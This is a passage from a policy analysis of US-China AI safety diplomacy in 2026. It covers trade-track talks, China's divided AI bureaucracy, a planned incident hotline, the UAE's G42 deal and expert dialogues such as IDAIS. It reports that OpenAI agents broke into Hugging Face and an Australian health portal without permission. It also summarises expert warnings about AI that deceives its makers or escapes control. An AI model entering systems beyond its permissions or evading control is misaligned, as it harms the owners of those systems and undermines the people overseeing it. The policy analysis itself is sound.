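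Like the similar declaration that Putin could make, this pledge requires little of civilian officials and is hard to check. It is also vague. If an AI system warns a commander of incoming missiles and recommends a response, and he has four minutes to approve it, a human is formally in control. Neither government said whether this would satisfy the pledge.

China chose different negotiators for its AI talks with Britain, held in Beijing in May 2025. The foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side. Asia Society suggests that a government's choice of lead office is a sign of how it understands the problem. If so, the ministry saw AI mainly as a matter of relations with Washington at the Geneva talks, and as a question of international security at the Beijing talks. An arms control official knows more about verification and notification than a regional specialist does. But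 both departments belong to the foreign ministry, which cannot give orders to the army or the internet regulator.

### AI joins the trade talks

The talks resumed under President Trump, who agreed with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government discussions on AI. China announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society noted in June that Washington had issued no equivalent statement.

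By September a different group of officials was discussing AI. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) reported on the trade discussions and mentioned only in its final sentence that the teams had also talked about AI. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

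Bessent gave more detail in an interview reported in 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, saying that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. The main risks he listed were runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also said that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Two months later, Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. If the two governments cannot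 agree on a name, they may not agree on what counts as a serious incident either.

Putting AI into the trade talks solved one of the problems of the Geneva talks, because He and Bessent can both speak to their presidents. But neither man runs an agency that tests AI models, and the AI talks now depend on the state of the trade relationship. When they met in New York, the trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and a quarrel over tariffs could have ended both sets of talks. Negotiators also face a temptation to trade safety measures for soybeans or chips, even though a warning about a runaway AI agent is useful to both countries regardless of tariffs.

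### Was there a November round?

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. After the New York meeting, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, which suggested a meeting around the Asia-Pacific summit there on 18 and 19 November. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

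Trump and Xi met on 19 November and discussed AI. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) names four of the Chinese officials who sat with Xi: Cai Qi, his chief of staff; Wang Yi, the foreign minister; He Lifeng; and Huang Kunming, who became party secretary of the host province in 2022. It mentions no separate session on AI, and Bessent did not describe one when he listed the trip's achievements the next day. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, appeared in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November and still said the next dialogue was set for November.

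By early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate round of talks or named anyone who attended one. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments also described the leaders' conversation differently. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go much further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But his wording varied within the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" to launching a "major military operation". Letting a drone pick its own target in a small skirmish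 would break the first version of the promise but perhaps not the others.

According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account presents this as Xi's view and does not mention the military. The only thing it says both leaders agreed to draw up is an action plan for the relationship as a whole. China may have accepted more than it published. Until it confirms Bessent's version, Chinese officers have no public instruction to follow, and American officers have only a television interview to go on.

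Trump's enthusiasm had limits too. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the Shenzhen summit. In September he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Who is responsible for AI in China

No Chinese agency is in overall charge of AI, so the officials who attend talks can speak for only part of the government. The table below combines Asia Society's description of the main bodies with the two governments' lists from Geneva.

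| Body | Role in AI | Senior leader with influence over it | Named at Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Registers generative AI services and requires security assessments | Cai Qi | Yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Zhang Guoqing | Yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, data centres and chip supply | Ding Xuexiang, with some influence for He Lifeng | Yes |
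| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding | Ding Xuexiang | Yes |
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in international talks | Wang Yi | Yes |
| Commerce ministry | Trade and export controls | He Lifeng | No |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and companies' network security | Cai Qi has some influence | No |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Cai Qi has some influence | No |
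| Armed forces | Military uses | Xi Jinping | No |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct control over what Chinese companies release, because a generative AI service needs its clearance. It is also the country's internet censor, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Foreign negotiators can therefore expect Chinese safety assessments to cover political content. The CAC's technical partners also work on more familiar dangers. In September 2025, a national standards committee and CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency centre, published the second version of a framework that grades AI risks and covers loss of control and misuse for biological or nuclear weapons.

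The armed forces follow AI through a separate system. Since 2018, the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission has had small teams in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen looking for commercial breakthroughs with military uses. They can report upwards without going through any of the ministries that negotiate with foreigners.

Few of the leaders who oversee these bodies have a technical background. He Lifeng studied public finance and was a local official in Xiamen when Xi arrived as deputy mayor in 1985. He spent most of his career in the surrounding province, later ran the NDRC for six years, and became vice-premier in 2023. Cai Qi trained in politics and economics and worked in two provinces where Xi was also rising. He now controls Xi's schedule and paperwork as head of the party's General Office, and sits on the commissions for cyberspace and national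 security.

Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science policy, worked as an engineer, but he owes his later rise to administrative work for Xi, first as his aide in Shanghai from 2007 and then as head of his office in Beijing. Zhang Guoqing, the former arms executive, is the only one of the four without a well-known early connection to Xi. His move to Shanghai in December 2026 may increase his influence over AI, because the city has one of China's main AI laboratories and is to host the international AI organisation that Xi has proposed.

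These careers fit Su and Tao's finding about ties to the top leader. Such ties are partly helpful for an AI agreement. He Lifeng can tell Xi that a foreign proposal is worth accepting and be believed. A better-qualified negotiator whom Xi hardly knew might have to send the same advice through several offices, each with reasons to change it.

He Lifeng cannot instruct the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the army or the security services. Cai Qi is better placed to bring a security warning to Xi, and Asia Society expects him to become important to the dialogue. Cai was present in Shenzhen, but he accompanies Xi to most important meetings, so this does not prove that he is already important to the dialogue. Both He Lifeng and Cai were born in 1955 and would retire at the 2027 congress if the party kept to its customary age limit. An American government that relies on either man may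 have less than a year to work with him.

### The expertise–authority gap

Asia Society's analysts used the phrase "expertise-authority gap" in June 2026 to explain why talks that presidents have approved still produce so little. Their argument starts from five things a government must do to take part in serious AI safety cooperation:

- test and evaluate models
- judge the risks to national security
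- weigh the effects on industry
- conduct the diplomacy
- get a political decision

If five separate bodies do these things, each one needs the others. Suppose American and Chinese diplomats agree that a model able to design a biological weapon should not go on sale. Enforcing that means choosing a test for the ability, deciding what score is too high, and stopping the company from selling the model. The diplomats can do none of these, and a technical institute can do only the first. A security agency might be able to stop the release but not know whether the test was any good. Each government can therefore sign the agreement in good faith and still fail to carry it out.

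China's foreign ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct other agencies. Chinese laboratories and institutes can evaluate models but cannot set national policy. Some of the most capable belong to a network formed in 2025, which can bring people together but has no official authority to regulate.

The same analysts found that expertise and authority over AI were split among US agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had the government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had voluntarily agreed to let it examine their systems, but it could not stop a release. The security agencies had more power but less experience of testing models. A June executive order began to create a classified testing process focused on cyber risks, and agencies were still competing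 for control of it. Bessent had the president's confidence, but his staff was small and his department had little experience with AI.

The Department of Energy is a partial exception. Since April 2024 its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting. In this field, one institution has the secret knowledge, the technical staff and a security mission. Asia Society suggests that the two countries might therefore find it easier to start with chemical, biological and nuclear risks than with cyber risks, where each suspects the other of attacking it.

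The US government has also removed an expert for political reasons. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His replacement was a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. One might expect a specialist in Beijing to lose a post over his associations too, but Burns was free to take another job and complain about his removal.

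A democracy with competitive elections, a free press and most of the world's leading AI companies has the same gap, so a good part of it must come from something the two countries share, not from the way authoritarian states choose their officials. Private companies developed frontier AI quickly, and its risks cut across departments that governments had set up for other purposes. Governments were similarly slow to build institutions for nuclear technology.

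Authoritarian politics could still make the gap wider or harder to close. Asia Society writes that China's AI bureaucracy is fragmented "by design", and that since 2022 Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge of all AI policy. A ruler who fears rivals has reason to divide authority this way. In Washington, the fragmentation seems to come more from competition between agencies, which a president could settle at little personal risk.

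This difference is hard to test. A cautious manager with no fear of rivals might divide a large subject in the same way, and Asia Society describes the two bureaucracies without measuring the gap in either. A useful test would be to track a warning about an AI model in each country and record how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it. Until then, the evidence better supports a shared problem, possibly with different causes, than a distinctively Chinese one.

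The gap could also lead the two sides to misread each other. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, which American officials can easily hear as a request for valuable technology. When American companies work closely with security agencies on testing, Chinese officials may conclude that those companies are part of the military effort. People who understand testing well would find it easier to separate the technical request from the political one, but they have mostly been missing from the talks.

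### The incident channel

The incident notification channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but very little about it is public. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was already running. But in November, Bessent spoke of an agreement to establish it. Perhaps a basic line exists without rules for using it.

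According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. He and Bessent negotiated it, so their offices might run it, but a finance official who received a technical warning overnight could do little except look for someone who understood it. CNCERT/CC would be a better choice for China because it already handles computer emergencies and helped write the framework for grading AI risks. The United States could pair CAISI's specialists with an agency that already operates around the clock. Each desk would also need a quick way to reach a political leader, or the channel would have its own expertise–authority gap.

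The threshold for sending an alert may be harder to agree on. Three recent incidents show how much depends on the wording:

| Incident in 2026 | An AI agent acted out of control | China suffered harm | A mistake by military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Yes | No reported harm | No |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal without permission | Yes | No | No |
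| An American military system misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material | No | No reported harm | Yes |

The Australian and military cases come from CCTV, which relied on CNN for its account of the ship. American forces had begun preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped write it.

If each government had to report only incidents that harmed the other, none of the three would have qualified. A rule about runaway agents, the danger that Bessent emphasised, would have covered the first two. Only a rule that included military mistakes would have covered the ship incident, and the Pentagon seems very unlikely to tell China about such a mistake while still investigating it. A Chinese commander would presumably be just as reluctant. Military near misses may therefore go unreported under any political system, even though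 they could start a war.

A government can only pass on a warning it has received, so the channel also needs domestic rules about how quickly developers must report incidents. The agent entered the Australian portal in June, and OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September, although it may have told officials earlier. Bessent has made honest reporting less awkward for American officials by insisting that OpenAI's managers were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Officials have less to lose by reporting an incident when they can blame a company for it. A Chinese official would find it harder to blame a company that was close to the state or to his own superiors.

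Earlier hotlines between the United States and China give reason to doubt that such a line would work in a crisis. The two countries set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. When NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent many hours trying to reach someone in authority in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

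One explanation is that Chinese officials fear for their careers and may not dare to speak until the leadership has decided what to say. Another is that China stayed silent deliberately to send a message. After Belgrade, China was the injured party and its leaders were angry, and in 2023 the defence ministry said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call. China has also long suspected that hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near its coast.

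The Soviet experience suggests that authoritarian government alone does not explain the silence. The hotline between Moscow and Washington opened in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly the two leaders exchanged messages. It carried text instead of speech, so each side could translate a message and agree on a reply. The Soviet government was the first to use it in a crisis, when war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967.

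China has also been willing to send routine notices. In September 2024 it told the United States in advance that it would test a long-range missile over the Pacific, which its forces had not done for decades. It had time to prepare that notice calmly, and it wanted people to see the successful launch. Neither would be true of an AI accident. However, memorable crises are a biased sample, because people don't write about calls that officers answer promptly.

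The AI channel would probably work better if it used written messages, as the Soviet one did. The two desks could exchange test messages every day and report small, harmless incidents from the start. After dozens of routine notices, an official would have a form, a precedent and an experienced colleague to help with the next one. Daily use would also mean that if one desk stopped answering during a tariff dispute, the other government would find out before it had an accident to report.

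Even a good channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a small step in that direction, though it would not commit anyone to using them. The exchange would also require people who test models to attend, and no public account of the 2026 talks shows that any did.

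### One man in Abu Dhabi

In the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, one person holds powers over AI that China and the United States divide among many people. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser and a brother of the president. He also chairs G42, the country's main AI company, and MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI. A foreign government that reaches an understanding with him is therefore dealing with the security services, the main AI developer and the source of much of the country's AI funding.

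Before the United States made any formal agreement on AI with the UAE, American officials and members of Congress worried that G42's links to Chinese companies could give China access to American technology. By early 2024 G42 had said it was removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included security assurances to both governments. A large Chinese or American company would probably not have changed course so quickly at a foreign government's request.

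Trump announced a larger AI partnership during a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The plan included a five-gigawatt data centre campus. G42 would build it, and American companies would use most of it. The UAE agreed to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting advanced chips to other countries. It also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

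Delivery lagged behind the announcement. American officials kept arguing about security, and the first export licences, in the autumn of 2025, went to American companies operating in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for G42, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. If the two figures count chips in the same way, that was about a third of what G42 had hoped to receive in a year. The first part of the campus, planned for 2026, was to have 200 megawatts of capacity, 4% of the total.

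The delay came mostly from Washington, where several agencies had to agree, so concentrated authority in Abu Dhabi sped up only the Emirati side of the deal. That authority also made the Emirati promises more believable, because the man responsible for national security could give orders to the company that would receive the chips. In China, He Lifeng might make a similar promise and then have to persuade the industry ministry, the CAC and the army to honour it.

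The comparison with China is imperfect. The UAE is small, depends on the United States for its defence, and cannot make advanced chips. Washington could withhold further licences if G42 broke the rules, and American companies would operate much of the equipment. A country in that position might have kept its promises even if its government had been much more divided. Saudi Arabia is a closer comparison to the UAE, though it too has a powerful ruling family. The American government approved the same number of chips for a state-backed Saudi company at the same time.

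Tahnoon's position only partly closes the gap between expertise and authority. Salehi could check the centrifuge calculations in the Iran talks himself, but Tahnoon is not an AI researcher. He can order G42's engineers to tell him what they know, which is quicker than asking another ministry, but they may not give him bad news about his own company.

The arrangement also removes people who might object. In a divided government, a security agency can investigate an AI company and a regulator can contradict both, but in Abu Dhabi the man supervising the investigation would also chair the company. Russia has a milder version of this problem with Sberbank, whose chief executive sits on the presidential AI commission. Business links between the UAE and US governments make the problem worse. Two weeks before the May 2025 partnership announcement, it became public that MGX had used a digital currency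 issued by the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given term of the partnership served security or someone's investments.

These drawbacks would be most serious after an accident. The partnership mainly controls where chips go and who can use them, and an American official can check much of that from licences, deliveries and visits to the data centres. Dangerous behaviour by a G42 model would be much harder to see from outside. Tahnoon could report it to Washington within minutes, without asking anyone's permission. But if he expected G42 to lose its next shipment of chips as a result, he would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and nobody else in the country could overrule him.

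## Expert networks and unofficial dialogues on AI

Few people who test AI models have attended the official talks between China and the United States, but Chinese and Western scientists have been meeting separately since 2023. These meetings are largely Track 2, meaning that the participants are outside experts who don't speak for a government. The meetings can help an AI agreement only if the Chinese participants can pass on what they learn to someone with power.

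### How scientists reach the leadership

The Politburo holds regular study sessions, at which an expert usually lectures and Xi Jinping then speaks. The session on 25 April 2025 was only the second on AI, and the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. In its summary of the session, the party wrote of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

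The party did not publish Zheng's lecture. Three months after giving it, he warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but the leadership chooses both the subject and the lecturer, so a study session is better evidence of the leaders' existing interests than of an expert's influence on them. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the Politburo had already discussed AI as a public safety risk, alongside natural disasters and food safety, two months before the lecture.

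Expert committees are a slower route, but they produce written documents. Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired an advisory body to the science ministry. In 2021 the body published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee for AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council.

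Other experts rely on their personal standing. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs a centre for international security at Tsinghua and knows which ideas diplomats can use.

State-backed laboratories have their own links with officials, especially local ones. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao argues that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. The argument is shrewd because a city leader can support a prestigious local project without having a view on whether AI will escape human control.

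Such support can end suddenly. In July 2025 Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, then Shanghai's party secretary, who spoke of combining AI development with safety. Sixteen months later the party put Chen under investigation. Fortunately for the scientists, his successor, Zhang Guoqing, is not new to the subject. He represented Xi at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

AI developers also have access to senior leaders. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Experts who want a model tested for longer are competing for leaders' attention with people who promise economic growth.

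### China's counterpart to a safety institute

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for AI safety in November 2023. Several Chinese groups then seem to have competed to become China's equivalent, some in Beijing and others in Shanghai. In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) instead. It has eight founding members:

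- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads
- two think tanks under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development

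Making everyone a member meant the government did not have to choose one over the others. The design doesn't need an authoritarian explanation, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. It might still reflect the same instinct that has led Xi to avoid putting one leader in charge of AI.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign experts and institutes. It can also advise the government and bring its members together, but it cannot require a company to submit a model or stop a release. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. The British institute cannot ban a model either, but it began with about £50 million a year, soon had more than 100 staff, and tests models itself. Foreign scientists who visit it will meet people who test models full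 time.

Some of CnAISDA's members test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how one of them, CAICT, invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates. Registration is presumably voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can choose not to take part.

CnAISDA's relationship with the government is unclear. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the economic planning commission, became the first official to confirm publicly that the network had government support, but he did not say what form it took. Because CnAISDA has no known superior in the government, it can explore ideas that a ministry would have to reject, but foreigners cannot tell who will read its reports.

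### Five dialogues

The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao founded the series with fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | Main concern | Main proposals |
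|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Agreements on emergencies, safety guarantees, research on verification |
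| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Tests before and after release, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Tests and, where necessary, delayed releases, under legal rules |

IDAIS lists 32 signatories to the Shanghai statement, 15 of whom work for Chinese institutions. They include Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, two experts from CAICT, and the heads or founders of two AI companies, Stepfun and RealAI. None gave a ministry as an employer. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, attended the meeting but is not on the list, although two of his researchers are. As the head of a state laboratory, he may have to be more careful about what he signs, or he may just have missed the signing.

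The signatories believed that some existing AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. In earlier statements they had mostly treated this as a future danger. After the meeting they presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. IDAIS does not name the officials. It reported that those who met the scientists after the 2024 Beijing dialogue were enthusiastic, but polite officials would seem enthusiastic anyway, and organisers want to report success.

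The subject had become more urgent by the London meeting. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the statement, in which participants predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked for legally binding rules rather than voluntary promises alone, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility. The statement deals only with attackers outside government, which made it easier for both delegations to sign but leaves out what the two governments might do to each other with the same tools.

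### Tracing ideas into official text

Chinese officials now use much of the scientists' vocabulary. It is often doubtful that they learned it at these meetings, given the dates and the other possible sources.

| Official or semi-official step | Possible source | Evidence of a link | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Oxford dialogue | Both deal with keeping AI controllable | The initiative came about two weeks earlier |
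| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | Venice dialogue | Experts at a state laboratory quoted the Venice meeting when explaining the framework | The framework appeared the day after the meeting ended |
| Company safety commitments, December 2024 | Policies of OpenAI and Anthropic | CAICT referred to both companies' policies | The commitments are voluntary |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Shanghai dialogue | Both deal with loss of control | Less than two months separated them |
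| Standards group on AI safety, early 2026 | Shanghai dialogue | The chair attended and a vice-chair signed | Their jobs would explain both roles |

The first row shows why similar wording is weak evidence. The foreign ministry's text of China's initiative already called for AI to become more "controllable", and the norms from Xue Lan's committee had used similar language two years earlier. If Xue influenced policy, he did so as an adviser at home, and the international dialogues may have added little.

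The company commitments provide the clearest example of a Chinese institution openly using foreign safety ideas in its own work. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to set up safety teams and test their models. When CAICT asked them how they were carrying this out, it encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and pointed to the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, CAICT could have found those policies online without meeting any foreign experts.

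The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework is the most important of these texts, because it guides the people who write China's technical standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version in 2024. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compared the two in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* and found that the second gives more prominence to misuse, loss of control and the danger that AI will reduce the value of labour. The danger to labour is not a main theme of the IDAIS statements, so the drafters were evidently updating their whole view of AI rather than copying from one group of scientists.

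Sheehan asked people involved what the new passages on safety meant. They told him, in effect, that the government had put the subject on its agenda but had not yet settled on a position. If so, experts may have more influence now than they will once officials have committed to one.

There are other explanations for the changes. The party's Central Committee had already called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024, and Chinese companies had far more capable models by the time TC260 revised its framework. The risks that Bessent raised with China in September 2026 also resembled those in the London statement. But Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington in the same month as the London meeting, so Bessent would probably have worried about hackers without the scientists' statement.

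The new standards group is probably the scientists' best opportunity to shape official text. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists Zhou Bowen as the group's chair and Wei Kai of CAICT, who signed the Shanghai statement, as one of its four vice-chairs. The other three vice-chairs come from China's computer emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry, and a government body that evaluates information security. At the first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou suggested that countries could recognise one another's test results.

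Such a group could connect expertise with authority, because scientists would have to persuade security officials who were missing from the Geneva talks. It could also change the scientists' proposals into something its security members find more useful. TC260 published a third version of the framework in September 2026. Comparing the group's drafts with its final standards would show whose suggestions were kept.

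Much of what English-speaking readers know about these networks comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that released the 2026 edition of its survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July. Concordia AI also takes part in the field it surveys. Its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, and it helped the Shanghai AI Lab write a framework for managing severe risks. This gives it some reason to think the experts matter, but it also publishes discouraging results. In May 2026 it reported that models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control had stagnated.

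### Travel, sanctions and permitted opinions

Chinese AI researchers are not entirely free to meet foreigners. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards. Soon after, The Information reported that some people at DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and China has published no such rule.

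The restrictions do not stop everyone. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both travelled to London in April 2026. Well-known professors may get permission more easily than engineers who know how a company's latest model works, though the engineers would contribute more to a discussion of testing. The lists of signatories are slight evidence of this. Three people from Chinese AI companies signed in Beijing and two in Shanghai, but only one in Venice and none near Oxford. But the two European meetings were before the reported advice, so the cost and inconvenience of travel may explain the difference. The safest course for organisers is to hold some meetings in China.

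American rules create another obstacle. In 2025 the Commerce Department added BAAI and the AI company Zhipu to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods, software or technology. People from both had signed earlier IDAIS statements. The listing does not forbid conversation, and published research is exempt, but an American who discusses unpublished testing methods with a BAAI scientist could break the law. Cautious universities and companies will probably avoid such meetings. The government has some reason for concern, because learning how to test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build it. Sheehan thinks experts could still share general information about their tests, and that this would be worthwhile because Chinese companies do much less testing for severe risks than American ones.

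Third countries can help. Singapore has worked with BAAI on finding weaknesses in models. Participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included Hu Naying of CAICT, who had signed the Shanghai statement, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

It is harder to know whether participants say what they think. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and professors understand which subjects are safe. Human extinction seems to be a safe subject. At a large, government-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". He was speaking in China, so he was not simply telling foreigners what they wanted to hear.

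Other subjects are more sensitive. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China increasingly builds political requirements into its technical standards for AI. A scientist who objected to this would take a much greater career risk than one who warned about rogue machines. Even when an expert openly disagrees with foreigners, the reason can be unclear. After the launch of CnAISDA, Fu Ying disagreed with Bengio, arguing that open-source models can be safer because more people can find their faults. She may well believe this, but the argument also serves China's interests, since China has many of the leading open-source developers. Western participants who work for AI companies have interests to protect as well.

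Finally, none of these people can negotiate for their governments. Xi may admire Yao, but there is no public evidence that Yao can get a decision from him, as Velikhov did from Gorbachev. An unofficial group can work out which test would detect a dangerous model, but officials would still have to agree to use it.

### A route to power or a cooperative face?

The hopeful interpretation is that a few well-connected scientists have persuaded the Chinese state to take severe AI risks seriously. Singer and colleagues regard the creation of CnAISDA as a significant victory for these scientists. The scientists' places in the standards group also suggest that the government wants their help. The sceptical interpretation is that China mainly wants to take part in international meetings, and these experts are agreeable people to send. Singer and colleagues also think that the wish to participate globally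 probably explains most of the government's support for CnAISDA.

Some details favour the sceptics. CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, and its website appeared to exist only in English. More substantially, CAICT's president warned at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai in July 2025, attended by many foreigners, that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* points out that a 58-page safety report CAICT published that November does not discuss these dangers. The report gives loss of control a "medium-low" priority, because CAICT considered it very serious but unlikely in the near future.

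This may not be hypocrisy, because CAICT ranks risks by probability as well as severity, and a sincere expert could have agreed with its ranking in 2025. CAICT has since extended its own safety tests to some of the most severe risks.

China's internet regulator was willing to host experts' work on AI safety at the World Internet Conference, which it organises, but the politicians did not repeat it. In November 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led about 40 experts in writing the conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They proposed international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of dangerous models. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to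 Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly judges that many academic debates on AI governance have had little effect on policy.

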